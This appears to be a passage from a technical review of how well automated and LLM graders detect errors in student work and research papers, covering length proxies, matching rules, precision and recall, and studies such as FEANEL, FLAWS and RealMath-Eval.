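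Perelman also cites earlier measurements of how well Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, detected errors. Criterion found about 25% of preposition errors, and about 20% of the preposition errors it reported were false alarms. It found about 40% of errors in articles ("a" and "the"), with about 10% false alarms among those it reported. These figures come from different studies and years than the 97%, but they make it hard to believe that e-rater agreed with human readers because it found the same errors.

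In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) replied for ETS that e-rater could flag Babel-generated essays without affecting a large set of essays written in good faith. They added that using Babel was only one strategy for gaming the system. Perelman responded that students can't use the generator in an exam, but can learn to pad their essays and memorise long words, which the flag would probably miss. He also noted that the new version of e-rater still gave moderate to high scores to the essays it flagged.

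The problem remained when neural networks replaced the hand-picked proxies. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two neural scorers gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30. One counted rare words such as "legerdemain" against the essay and common words in its favour, so its proxies differed from e-rater's. Neither scorer checked the essay's logic.

Today's language models can comment on an essay's argument, which e-rater could not, but a proxy such as length could still produce some of their agreement with humans. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, measured how much agreement length alone produces on 1,199 essays from a standard public collection. They gave the longest essay on each topic the top score and the shortest the bottom score, and scored the rest in between by length. This reached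 a QWK of 0.523, compared with 0.769 between two human raters. The best of four small models that run on a consumer graphics card reached 0.388. A QWK of about 0.5 on these essays is therefore no evidence that a grader has found any errors.

The small models matched human scores less closely than the word count did, partly because they gave length too little weight, marking long essays lower relative to short ones than the human raters did. Larger models don't necessarily rely on length more than people do either. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), human scores of 24,728 American school essays had a correlation of 0.71 with word count, so length alone accounted for about half of their variation. For scores from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, the correlation was 0.47. Kucia and colleagues infer that the model paid more attention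 to content. But noisier scores would also correlate less with length, so the lower figure is weak evidence for that. On essays by English learners, the model's scores had the higher correlation with length, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the humans. In the psychology assignments from the three British universities, surface features also predicted the models' marks better than the human ones.

Language models do seem to rely on fluency as a proxy, at least when grading essays. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) took student answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing and changed only their style, by adding grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two models graded the results, and each change significantly affected both models' essay grades, by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, even though the prompt told them not to be biased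 by style. Even the smallest of these effects could offset a good deal of missed content.

Keywords can serve as a proxy for understanding in science answers. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, a now-superseded open model, to write scoring rules for 12 middle-school science questions and then score answers by them. They compared its rules with educators' rules, using a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match.

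Given the educators' rules for the other 11 questions as examples, Mixtral wrote rules that reached a match of 0.664, and it scored 49.4% of the answers correctly. When the researchers also showed it a few answers with human grades, the match fell to 0.350, but accuracy fell only to 48.4%. One question asked students to explain how their model showed that heating water changes the movement of its molecules. After seeing graded answers, Mixtral wrote the rule "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." A student can satisfy that rule without knowing that the molecules speed up. In an article from the University of Georgia, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls this "over-inferring", where a student mentions a rise in temperature and the model infers that the student knows the particles move faster.

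Wu and colleagues emphasise that better rules went with more accurate scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across six set-ups. But a rank correlation doesn't show the size of the differences, which were small. Accuracy was 48.4% with the worst of Mixtral's rules and 50.4% with the educators' own. Both figures are poor for questions with two or three possible grades, so this is not an example of good scores from bad rules. Still, someone who saw only the scores could hardly have told the keyword rules from the educators' rules.

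### Errors found but scores still wrong

Sometimes a grader finds the errors but still gives a different score than the human graders. In the proof course, this made the model look too harsh. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report cases in which a model found the errors but scored far too leniently. They collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems, converted them to text and had experts score them step by step. Four models then scored the same answers using a reference solution and a rubric.

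One problem asked students to simplify a trigonometric function and then work out its properties. A student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a major error but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini had awarded marks for later steps that followed correctly from the wrong function, as many teachers do, but under the expert's reading of the rubric the mistake invalidated most of the later work.

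Another student had to find when a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first three terms and later summed a series incorrectly. Gemini named both problems and gave 10 out of 14 points, while the expert gave 5.

These are two of four cases that Mao and colleagues chose as illustrations. In the other two, Gemini gave credit for steps that the student had not written down. The researchers also sorted all 64 answers on which Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was mainly about how severely to penalise a mistake, while 20 involved gaps in the logic and 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation. So better error detection might not have brought the scores much closer for a sizeable minority of these answers.

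How much credit a grader gives depends partly on its instructions. When Habibullah and colleagues tested parts of the preamble that had disrupted so many graders, they traced the disruption to its two sentences about withholding credit, not to its harsh tone. The sentence "Never give partial credit" alone made two of three models stop grading properly.

People can apply the RealMath-Eval rubric consistently. A second evaluator marked 50 of the answers again without seeing the first scores, gave the same score to 82% of them and was never two or more points away. None of the models came close to that, although they did better on 224 answers that other language models had written to the same problems while posing as students:

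| Model | Same score as expert: students' answers | Same score: model-written answers | Two or more points off: students' answers | Two or more points off: model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The two sets contained similar proportions of weak, middling and strong answers, so a difference in correctness does not explain why the model-written ones were easier to score. Mao and colleagues suggest that students' errors are harder for models to assess because they are more varied. The errors in the model-written answers fell into tighter clusters, and the steps in those answers were easier for a language model to predict. Untidy presentation does not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers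 rewrote 72 inaccurately scored student answers in a standard format, Gemini's score was still at least two points off for 89% of them. Giving the graders two marked answers to the same problem didn't help much either, since Qwen and Gemini still matched the expert less than 40% of the time.

A developer who validates a grader on model-written answers may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will score students' work. The study covers only 14 problems, and newer models may do better.

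### Can such matches last over many scripts?

One objection to the worked example is that it depends on luck, because a grader that misses errors A and C might give the right score once but surely not on hundreds of scripts.

This is correct if the unjustified deductions have nothing to do with the missed ones. Let $m$ be the points that the grader should have deducted from a script but didn't, and $s$ the points that it deducted without good reason. The gap between its score and the human score is $m - s$. If $m$ and $s$ have the same average, the average squared gap is

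$$\operatorname{Var}(m) + \operatorname{Var}(s) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(m, s)$$

The two variances measure how much $m$ and $s$ vary from script to script. The covariance is positive when they tend to be high on the same scripts. If they rise and fall together, the gaps stay small, however many scripts the grader marks. The covariance is zero when they are unrelated, and the gaps are then large and agreement is poor.

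In a hypothetical class of 200, 100 students make both error A and error C, for which the teacher deducts a combined 3 points, and the other 100 make neither. The grader detects neither error but deducts 3 points from every short answer. Of the students with the errors, 90 write short answers, as do 10 of the students without them. The grader's score then matches the teacher's on 180 of the 200 answers. Its bias is zero and its QWK is 0.80, although its recall for these errors is zero. If answers with and without the errors were equally likely to be short, the scores would match on only 100 answers and the QWK would be 0.

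The objection is about the second case, but real classes are often more like the first, because students who misunderstand a topic tend to write less about it and less clearly. Testing the grader on another 10,000 students of the same kind would only confirm the QWK of 0.80.

If a grader always scores content one point too high and grammar one point too low, the two biases cancel and the total is right every time. Kucia and colleagues found that some biases are very stable. Llama-3.1-70B scored grammar in English learners' essays about one point too low on a five-point scale, and a sample of five essays was enough to detect this. When it used a full rubric to give the American school essays overall scores, its bias was so small compared with the scatter that detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

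Random mistakes on single criteria average out, but this does little to help students, because each still receives a list with several wrong marks.

A match that depends on a proxy breaks down when the proxy no longer correlates with the errors. The BABEL essays were an extreme case, but the same thing happens with real candidates. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China an average of more than half a point higher than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there may have had students memorise long passages. E-rater would give these high scores for being grammatical and well organised, while human raters might notice that they were somewhat off topic.

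Only 20 of the 200 answers in the class show that the grader is scoring by length. Ten short answers lose 3 points each although they don't contain the errors, and ten long answers lose none although they do. A researcher who suspects that a grader is using a proxy will therefore learn more from collecting answers like these than from enlarging the sample.

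## Measuring error detection against an annotated error list

A grader can match human scores and still miss errors, so researchers compare its list of errors with a list annotated by experts. The final calculation is simple, and most of the effort goes into deciding what counts as an error and when two entries describe the same error.

### Making the two lists

The experts need a set of error types before they start. In *FEANEL*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with two experienced teachers to define 29 types of error in school pupils' English, most of them tied to a part of speech. They also ranked the types so that annotators know which label to use when several mistakes overlap.

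The experts then mark where each error occurs (the marked text is called a span), along with its type and usually its severity. For FEANEL, English teachers with more than five years' experience corrected 1,000 essays, changing as little as possible, and a program extracted each change as one error. This gave 8,676 errors. The 500 secondary-school essays contained 5,671 of them, about one for every 11 words. Each error then received a type, a severity from 1 to 5 and an explanation.

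Even the number of errors depends on conventions like these. One pupil wrote that a shop's "clothes is very check now", which the teacher changed to "are very cheap". FEANEL counts this as a single subject-verb agreement error, although the pupil also wrote "check" for "cheap". Omissions need a convention too, because they leave no words to mark. An expert can attach a missing step to the nearest sentence or to the work as a whole, as long as the grader's entries follow the same rule.

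Studies need a way to settle disagreements between experts. For FEANEL, at least two experts independently explained each error, and another chose the best explanation and refined it. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a small test of feedback on learners' English, two raters discussed their disagreements about technical vocabulary until they agreed. That study also marked 39 grammar errors separately for identification and repair, which is sensible because a model can correct a sentence and still misdescribe the error.

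The errors a grader lists depend heavily on the prompt. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and checked that each error contradicted something else in its paper. Two older open models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures.

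Researchers also have to decide which part of the output to count. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents a reviewing system that keeps a log while it reads, and counts an error as found only if the finished review lists it as a weakness. By this rule, the system found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. Some of the errors counted as missed were in the log but not in the review. This is the right rule for feedback, since the person who gets the review never sees the log.

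### Matching the lists

Suppose a pupil hands in this report of an experiment:

> We heated 200 ml of water from 20 °C to 80 °C, a rise of 50 °C. This took six minutes, so the water warmed by 10 °C per minute. This shows that all liquids warm at this rate. We measured the heat in degrees.

The teacher lists four errors and an LLM grader lists five:

| Place | Teacher | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| "a rise of 50 °C" | Calculation, major: the rise is 60 °C | Calculation: the rise is 60 °C |
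| "all liquids warm at this rate" | Reasoning, major: the pupil tested only water | Science: other liquids warm at other rates |
| "We measured the heat in degrees" | Science, minor: degrees measure temperature, not heat | Style: avoid "we" |
| (no place) | Missing information, minor: the power of the heater | |
| "10 °C per minute" | | Calculation: the rate is wrong |
| "200 ml of water" | | Missing information: the amount of water |

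Let $E$ be the number of errors on the experts' list, $G$ the number on the grader's list and $M$ the number of matches, with each entry used at most once. Precision is then $M/G$ and recall is $M/E$, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2M}{E+G}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A grader with 100% recall and 5% precision has an F1 of only 0.10.

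A strict rule counts a match only if both the place and the type agree. A loose rule asks only whether the marked words overlap. It is also possible to read both entries and decide whether they make the same objection:

| Matching rule | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: same place and type | 1 | 20% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Loose: overlap only | 3 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Same place and same objection | 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.44 |

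The same grader scores poorly or fairly well depending on the rule. The strict rule gives no credit for the objection about other liquids, which is sound but has a different label. The loose rule gives credit for the complaint about "we", which has nothing to do with the confusion of heat and temperature. Reading the entries avoids both mistakes. It also shows that the grader found both major errors and neither minor one, which cannot be seen from the totals.

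This labelling problem also occurs with real graders. For the pupil's sentence about the shop, GPT-4o correctly explained that "clothes" needs a plural verb but labelled the error as a wrong choice of verb, so a strict rule would mark its answer wrong.

Reading the entries is laborious, so researchers often have another language model do it and check a sample. Alharbi's model judge counted an error as detected only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. A person who rechecked 63 of the judge's decisions agreed with 92.1% of them. Other studies, such as *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), report precision, recall and F1 under both a strict and a loose rule, which at least lets readers see how much the scores depend on the rule.

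### Natural errors and planted errors

FEANEL contains errors that pupils really made. Ye and colleagues gave each model the essay, the corrected version and the list of changes, and asked it to name the type of each error, rate its severity and explain it. The models did not have to find the errors themselves, so the results do not measure error detection.

The researchers tested 18 language-model set-ups. With definitions and an example in the prompt, the most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same error type as the experts for 76% of the errors from elementary schools and 78% of those from secondary schools. English teachers who had not worked on the list and had no special training agreed with the experts on 80% and 77%, respectively, in a sample of 1,000 errors. The best models therefore label errors about as well as a teacher who is new to the scheme. Severity was harder to agree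 on. On a five-point scale, the teachers' ratings differed from the list by an average of 0.99 points for elementary pupils and 0.72 for secondary pupils, and many of the models came closer to the list.

A researcher could use the same list to test detection by giving a grader only the essays. This test would measure how many real errors the grader finds, but not how often it flags errors in error-free essays, because Ye and colleagues removed all such essays.

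Natural errors have the advantage of being the ones that graders will meet. But experts have to find them first, which is expensive, and they overlook some. When researchers plant an error, they know what it is and where. The cost is that planted errors may be easier or harder than natural ones, or of a different kind. (Researchers also plant errors in one of two answers to see which a judge prefers, but that test produces a verdict and no list.)

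*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked out a paper's main claims, rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held, and discarded the errors it considered too easy. A fresh copy of the same model, told that the paper contained a planted error, then searched for each remaining error. GPT 5 found 726 of its own 1,358 errors and Gemini found 1,411 of its 2,971, and the researchers discarded all of these. After dropping files that would not compile and keeping one error per paper from each model, they had 713 altered papers.

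Five models then read the papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages each, the most serious first. The researchers limited the length of the passages, since a model could otherwise succeed by highlighting everything. A passage counted as a match if its wording was similar enough to a passage affected by the error, or if a language model judged that the two corresponded. This rule is loose because it doesn't require the tested model to explain what is wrong. But the automatic method gave the same answer as two human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where they agreed on whether a model had found the error.

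| Model | Found with first passage | Within three | Within ten | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT 5's lead comes from returning more passages. Nobody checked whether the passages that didn't match an annotated error contained real errors, so FLAWS measures recall but not precision.

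GPT 5's 61% miss rate also can't be taken as its miss rate for serious errors in general, because the researchers had already removed many easier errors. They first removed some that looked easy, and at the search stage they removed about half of the errors because a model could find them. FLAWS does establish that these models overlooked many errors serious enough to undermine a paper's main claims. People checked a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid.

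Newer models do better on planted errors that were not selected for difficulty. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number that differs slightly between the abstract and the main text, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. With a detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% of those in machine learning.

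Detection rates varied widely by model and type of error. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. On the same papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found about 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the false statements about cited work, which are hard to catch without knowing or looking up that work. Panels of language models decided which errors each review had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

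Planting errors well is difficult. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) found that the first errors he planted in psychology papers were far too easy to detect, so he made a harder set, partly by deleting information. The best system he tested found 71 of the 100 errors in the final set, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. He warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers. If omissions are common in real papers, 71% overstates the share of errors the best system would find there.

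### Equal counts, different errors

Comparing the number of errors that the experts and the grader report is no substitute for matching the errors themselves, as a radiology study shows. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had language models compare draft reports on chest X-rays with reference reports. Radiologists had already counted the clinically significant errors in each draft. Most of the models counted too many errors when the radiologists had marked fewer than six, and too few when they had marked more than six.

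A judge that always reported six errors, without reading anything, would show the same pattern. The real judges did better than that, and under one prompt, the error totals from three of the models had rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.56 with the experts' totals. Bologna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a good correlation with expert judgment does not guarantee accurate counting.

Even an accurate error count would not show that the judge found the right errors. If the radiologist lists a missed fracture, a wrong side and an invented nodule, and the judge lists three different errors, the counts are the same but recall is zero. The study compared error counts, overall and by type, but did not match individual errors, so it gives no figure for recall.

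The study does show that omissions are harder to count than false statements. The researchers planted one, two or three errors of a single type in reports covering many kinds of scan. The judges' counts were nearly right for false findings, but too low for missing findings whenever there was more than one. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation between the planted and reported numbers was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and about 0.75 for missing ones. The judges undercounted missing findings even though they had a reference report that contained them. A grader without a model answer has to infer what should be there.

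### How far people agree on the errors

Precision and recall mean little if a second expert would have made a different list. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, show how bad this can get. They paid crowd workers to compare short, computer-written hotel highlights with the hotel's full description, and to mark anything that the description did not support, took out of context or contradicted. Two groups of people marked the same highlights, as did several language models. The F1 scores below treat the human marks as the reference:

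| Descriptions | Rule | Two human groups | GPT-4o and humans | Gemma 3 and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Strict | 0.19–0.20 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Longer | Loose | 0.34 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.16 |
| Shorter | Strict | 0.11 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Shorter | Loose | 0.28 | 0.27–0.29 | 0.20–0.23 |

Even under the loose rule, agreement between the two human groups was only 0.34 at best. Schmidtová and colleagues' statement that no model matched the agreement between humans holds only for the longer descriptions. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o was about level with the humans, partly because it marked roughly twice as many spans as either group.

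Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When the company's experts examined 60 of the marked spans, they found no errors in 32. If that sample is typical, a grader that marked every real error and nothing else would have a recall of 28/60, or 47%, against the workers' list. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks like this one, with long texts and room for subjective judgment.

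Annotators who take more care still disagree. In translation, for example, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap F1 of 0.45 between two rounds of human marking, compared with about 0.30 between models and humans.

People also agree on scores more readily than on types of error. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked language models' answers to riddles from the speakers' own cultures. Two people independently gave each of 4,018 answers a score from 0 to 3 and one of 13 response types, such as "hallucinated" or "right category, wrong entity". Their agreement on the score, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.80. Agreement on the type was 0.41 when two types with the same score counted as partial agreement, and 0.31 when they did not.

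One riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, which they call the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate. Two models answered with the American attacks of 11 September 2001. Both answers scored 0, but their errors were labelled differently, one as the wrong entity in the right category and the other as "other", with a note about the date format. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such differences to guidelines that left too much room for interpretation, and use the error types only to describe their results. The models they tried as judges also agreed with people more on scores (0.79 to 0.83) than on error types (0.38 to 0.52).

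Such low agreement is more a reason to doubt strict matching than to abandon error lists. The two native speakers usually agreed that an answer was wrong, and they may often have agreed on why. Researchers can use several annotators, have an expert settle the differences, and report how well one human's list matches another's, using the same matching rule they apply to the grader. Readers need that human score to interpret the grader's, because an F1 of 0.30 is poor if two experts reach 0.80 but good if they reach only 0.34.

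Choosing errors that anyone can verify also helps annotators agree. In FLAWS, the annotators knew which errors had been planted. In all 58 cases that two of them checked, they agreed on whether the error was valid, and in 253 of 285 cases they agreed on whether a model had found it. But a list restricted to such errors does not measure whether a grader can spot a weak argument.

### Errors described in free text

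People and models can also describe problems in their own words instead of choosing from fixed types. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) collected 297 faulty outputs from language models on tasks such as translation, school mathematics and question answering, and wrote down the main problem with each. They then showed a range of models the task, the output and a correct answer, and asked for the most important issue. Another model decided whether the two descriptions matched. They matched in 65% to 69% of cases for the three strongest models and in 31% for the smallest.

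Some mismatches were real mistakes. In one case, a model's answer gave a name in English where the reference answer had it in Russian, so an automatic check for the reference text failed. GPT-4o blamed extra information in the answer, which could not have caused the failure. In another case, the annotator wrote that the output had stopped early because it reached its length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete. Both were right, but the comparison counted them as a mismatch. The strong models therefore probably gave a correct explanation more than two thirds of the time.

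The test was also easier than grading because the models were told that every output was faulty. Chirkova and colleagues report that models tend to list nonexistent issues when an output is correct. When asked for several issues, GPT-4o tended to list three regardless of the output, so a student with a perfect answer would likely get three corrections.

### Findings that are not on the list

When a grader names an error that the experts did not list, the usual calculation counts it as a false alarm, but sometimes the experts missed a real error. In Litvak's study, the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Its precision would be about 14% if all its other comments were treated as false, but the original papers also had unlisted flaws. Litvak therefore does not report precision. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) likewise finds that human and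 AI reviewers largely comment on different paragraphs, so using either one's comments as the complete list would make the other look unreliable.

The remedy is to have someone review the unmatched findings. Suppose that, in the report on heating water, the grader had objected to "10 °C per minute" because the water need not have warmed steadily. The teacher did not list this error but might accept it on review. The list would then have five errors, of which the grader found three. Counting matches by their meaning, precision rises from 40% to 60% and recall from 50% to 60%. The list still omits any errors that both the teacher and the grader missed, so the true recall may be lower. Using planted errors avoids this problem for recall but not for precision.

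To assess precision, Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each reviewing system on the original papers, which contained no planted errors. Panels of language models and automatic checks then sorted the flags into confirmed problems, false alarms and unclear cases. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, a detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but it also reduced the total number of flags from 131 to 69, so the share of false ones rose from 9% to 13%.

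Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable than general objections. Across the leading systems, the checks rejected 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. The checker for mathematics was part of the researchers' own reviewing system, so some of the objections it rejected may have been right.

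## Student work: matching scores and unmentioned errors

Most student work has no annotated list of errors. FEANEL has one, but it tests labelling, not detection. To learn what graders miss, researchers have mostly compared the grader's comments with a teacher's, or used answers whose errors they could establish in some other way.

### Good scores with few misconceptions

Zhao and colleagues analysed 3,041 answers that 79 students at a Spanish university had written to 50 open questions about software development. An instructor had given each answer a grade from 0 to 10 and a comment, and so had three inexpensive commercial models. The last four rows show what share of the comments did each thing:

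| | Instructor | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with instructor | | 0.813 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| MAE (points out of 10) | | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| Bias | | −0.55 | +1.28 | +0.06 |
| Flags a misconception | 15.0% | 7.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Points out missing content | 77.7% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| Suggests an improvement | 15.8% | 92.0% | 89.7% | 74.6% |
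| Praises something | 63.7% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 78.1% |

The models' grades agreed fairly well with the instructor's. Gemini's grades had almost no bias, and on software testing questions every model's correlation with the instructor was at least 0.84. But the models flagged misconceptions in only 5% to 7% of their comments, compared with 15% for the instructor.

The gap was widest on the weakest answers. On answers that the instructor graded 0 to 2, the instructor flagged a misconception in 31.5% of comments, and the models in only 5% to 7%. The models' rate hardly rose on these answers, although students with the lowest grades are presumably the most likely to have misunderstood something. The models suggested an improvement in 60% to 77% of their comments on these answers, compared with 3.3% for the instructor. Zhao and colleagues liken the models' feedback to a checklist of what the student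 covered. Such a comment would ask the student who attributed the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow to add the missing sentence about sunlight, but would not correct the error about the shadow.

These percentages are rough because a program counted a comment as flagging a misconception if it contained strings such as "confus" or "incorrect", and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. The program could miss a comment like "You treat a container as if it were a whole computer", which describes a misconception without using either string. Nobody compared the comments with a list of the misconceptions in the answers, so the study does not measure recall for the models or for the instructor, who may also have missed some.

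The models also wrote shorter comments, averaging 23 to 28 words compared with the instructor's 59. DeepSeek wrote about half as much as the instructor and flagged misconceptions about half as often, so brevity alone could explain its overall gap. Brevity is a poorer explanation for the gap on the weakest answers, where the instructor flagged misconceptions more than four times as often as any model, despite tending to write less about weak answers than about good ones.

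A better model or prompt might also narrow the gap. The three models saw no graded examples, and none of the dimensions they marked specifically concerned misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing whether an explicit instruction to look for misconceptions would help. Their study shows that a model's scores can correlate with human scores at about 0.8 even when its comments rarely mention a misconception, but it can't show how common this is among LLM graders.

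### Separate marks with the same information

The same models also gave each answer separate marks for coverage and accuracy, for justification and reasoning, and for terminology and clarity. These three sub-scores overlapped heavily, with correlations between them ranging from 0.82 to 0.99. The researchers left a fourth dimension, whether the student could transfer the concept, out of this analysis because the models marked it only as present or absent.

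Zhao and colleagues measured this overlap with the variance inflation factor (VIF):

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

$R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in sub-score $j$ that the other sub-scores predict. If they predict none of it, the VIF is 1. By a common rule of thumb, a VIF above 5 is a problem. Qwen's coverage mark had a VIF of 44.6, so Qwen's other two marks predicted 97.8% of the variation in coverage. Even the lowest VIF, 3.4 for DeepSeek's terminology mark, corresponds to 71%.

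The name comes from regression, where overlap between predictors inflates the variance of their estimated effects. When the researchers predicted the instructor's grade from DeepSeek's three marks, the terminology mark received a negative weight, even though on its own it had a correlation of 0.65 with the grade. This happened because the other two marks already accounted for nearly everything that terminology could contribute.

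The coverage mark has a correlation of 0.78 to 0.80 with the instructor's grades, which means it alone accounts for 61% to 64% of the variation in them. All three marks together also account for 61% to 64%, so the other two barely help to predict the grade.

Some correlation between coverage and reasoning marks is natural, because students who know a topic tend to cover it well and reason well about it. The instructor gave only one overall grade, so the study can't show how strongly a person's separate marks would have correlated. But with a correlation of 0.99, a teacher would learn almost nothing from the reasoning mark that the coverage mark had not already shown.

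### Steps that differ from the model answer

In formal logic, a computer can work out every permissible step, so researchers do not need a teacher's comments as the standard. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 516 half-finished proofs from a tutoring system in an undergraduate course. Seven language models played the student, and each wrote the next step of every proof. Each model then assessed its own steps under three conditions, which gave 10,836 solution-feedback pairs.

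The assessor had to label each step optimal, valid but suboptimal, or incorrect. An optimal step brought the proof closer to its conclusion, while a suboptimal one was valid under the rules but did not bring it closer. A step also counted as incorrect if the student cited the wrong rule or the wrong earlier lines to justify it.

On optimal steps, the models' average F1 scores were 0.94 to 0.99. On suboptimal steps F1 ranged from 0 to 0.76, and on incorrect ones from 0.04 to 0.55. The models failed in different directions:

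| Model | Suboptimal steps rejected as incorrect | Incorrect steps accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% |

Gemini accepted most steps, and Llama rejected most steps that were not optimal. The near-perfect results on optimal steps are less impressive than they look, because every assessor had the expert's next step in its prompt and could compare the student's step with it. In a class where most students follow the standard route, such a grader would match human scores closely, and its weakness would affect only the students who took a different route or made a mistake.

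Giving the assessors more information made almost no difference to their accuracy. Some also received the rule and the lines behind the expert's step, and some received another copy's feedback to review. In one proof, the student started from $\neg(\neg G \land B)$, which rules out only the case where $G$ is false and $B$ is true. The student cancelled the two negations and concluded that $G$ and $B$ were both true, which doesn't follow. The assessor with the least information wrote "Great job applying double negation here!" The reviewing copy recommended the correct rule, De Morgan's law, but told the student to try it before applying double negation, as if the step had only come too early.

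When two people rated samples of the feedback, it did worst on identifying the error and on giving guidance the student could act on.

The steps came from simulated students, and real students may make different mistakes. Each model assessed its own work, so the rates in the table come from different sets of steps, and a model may have accepted errors for the same reason it made them. Newer models have replaced all seven.

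### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 to get 3, then putting a minus sign in front because the numbers are negative. The answer, −3, is right, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. If the mark depends only on the final answer, any grader that can do the calculation will agree with the teacher's score, whether or not it notices the faulty rule.

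Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, looked for such cases among 20,964 real answers with explanations from the mathematics platform Eedi. Experts had labelled 343 of them, just under 2%, as correct answers with flawed reasoning. Of these, 71% came from just two of the 15 questions: the subtraction above and an equivalent-fractions problem. In both, a common faulty method happens to give the right result for the numbers chosen. Changing the numbers would therefore expose many of these misconceptions without any AI.

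The researchers tested five models on 61 of the cases. Two small models they had trained on Eedi data recognised at least 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers, but under 58% of those behind right ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, found 83.6% of the misconceptions behind right answers and wrongly flagged 6% of the answers with sound reasoning. Two Llama models found about as many misconceptions as Gemini but wrongly flagged 32% and 45% of the answers with sound reasoning.

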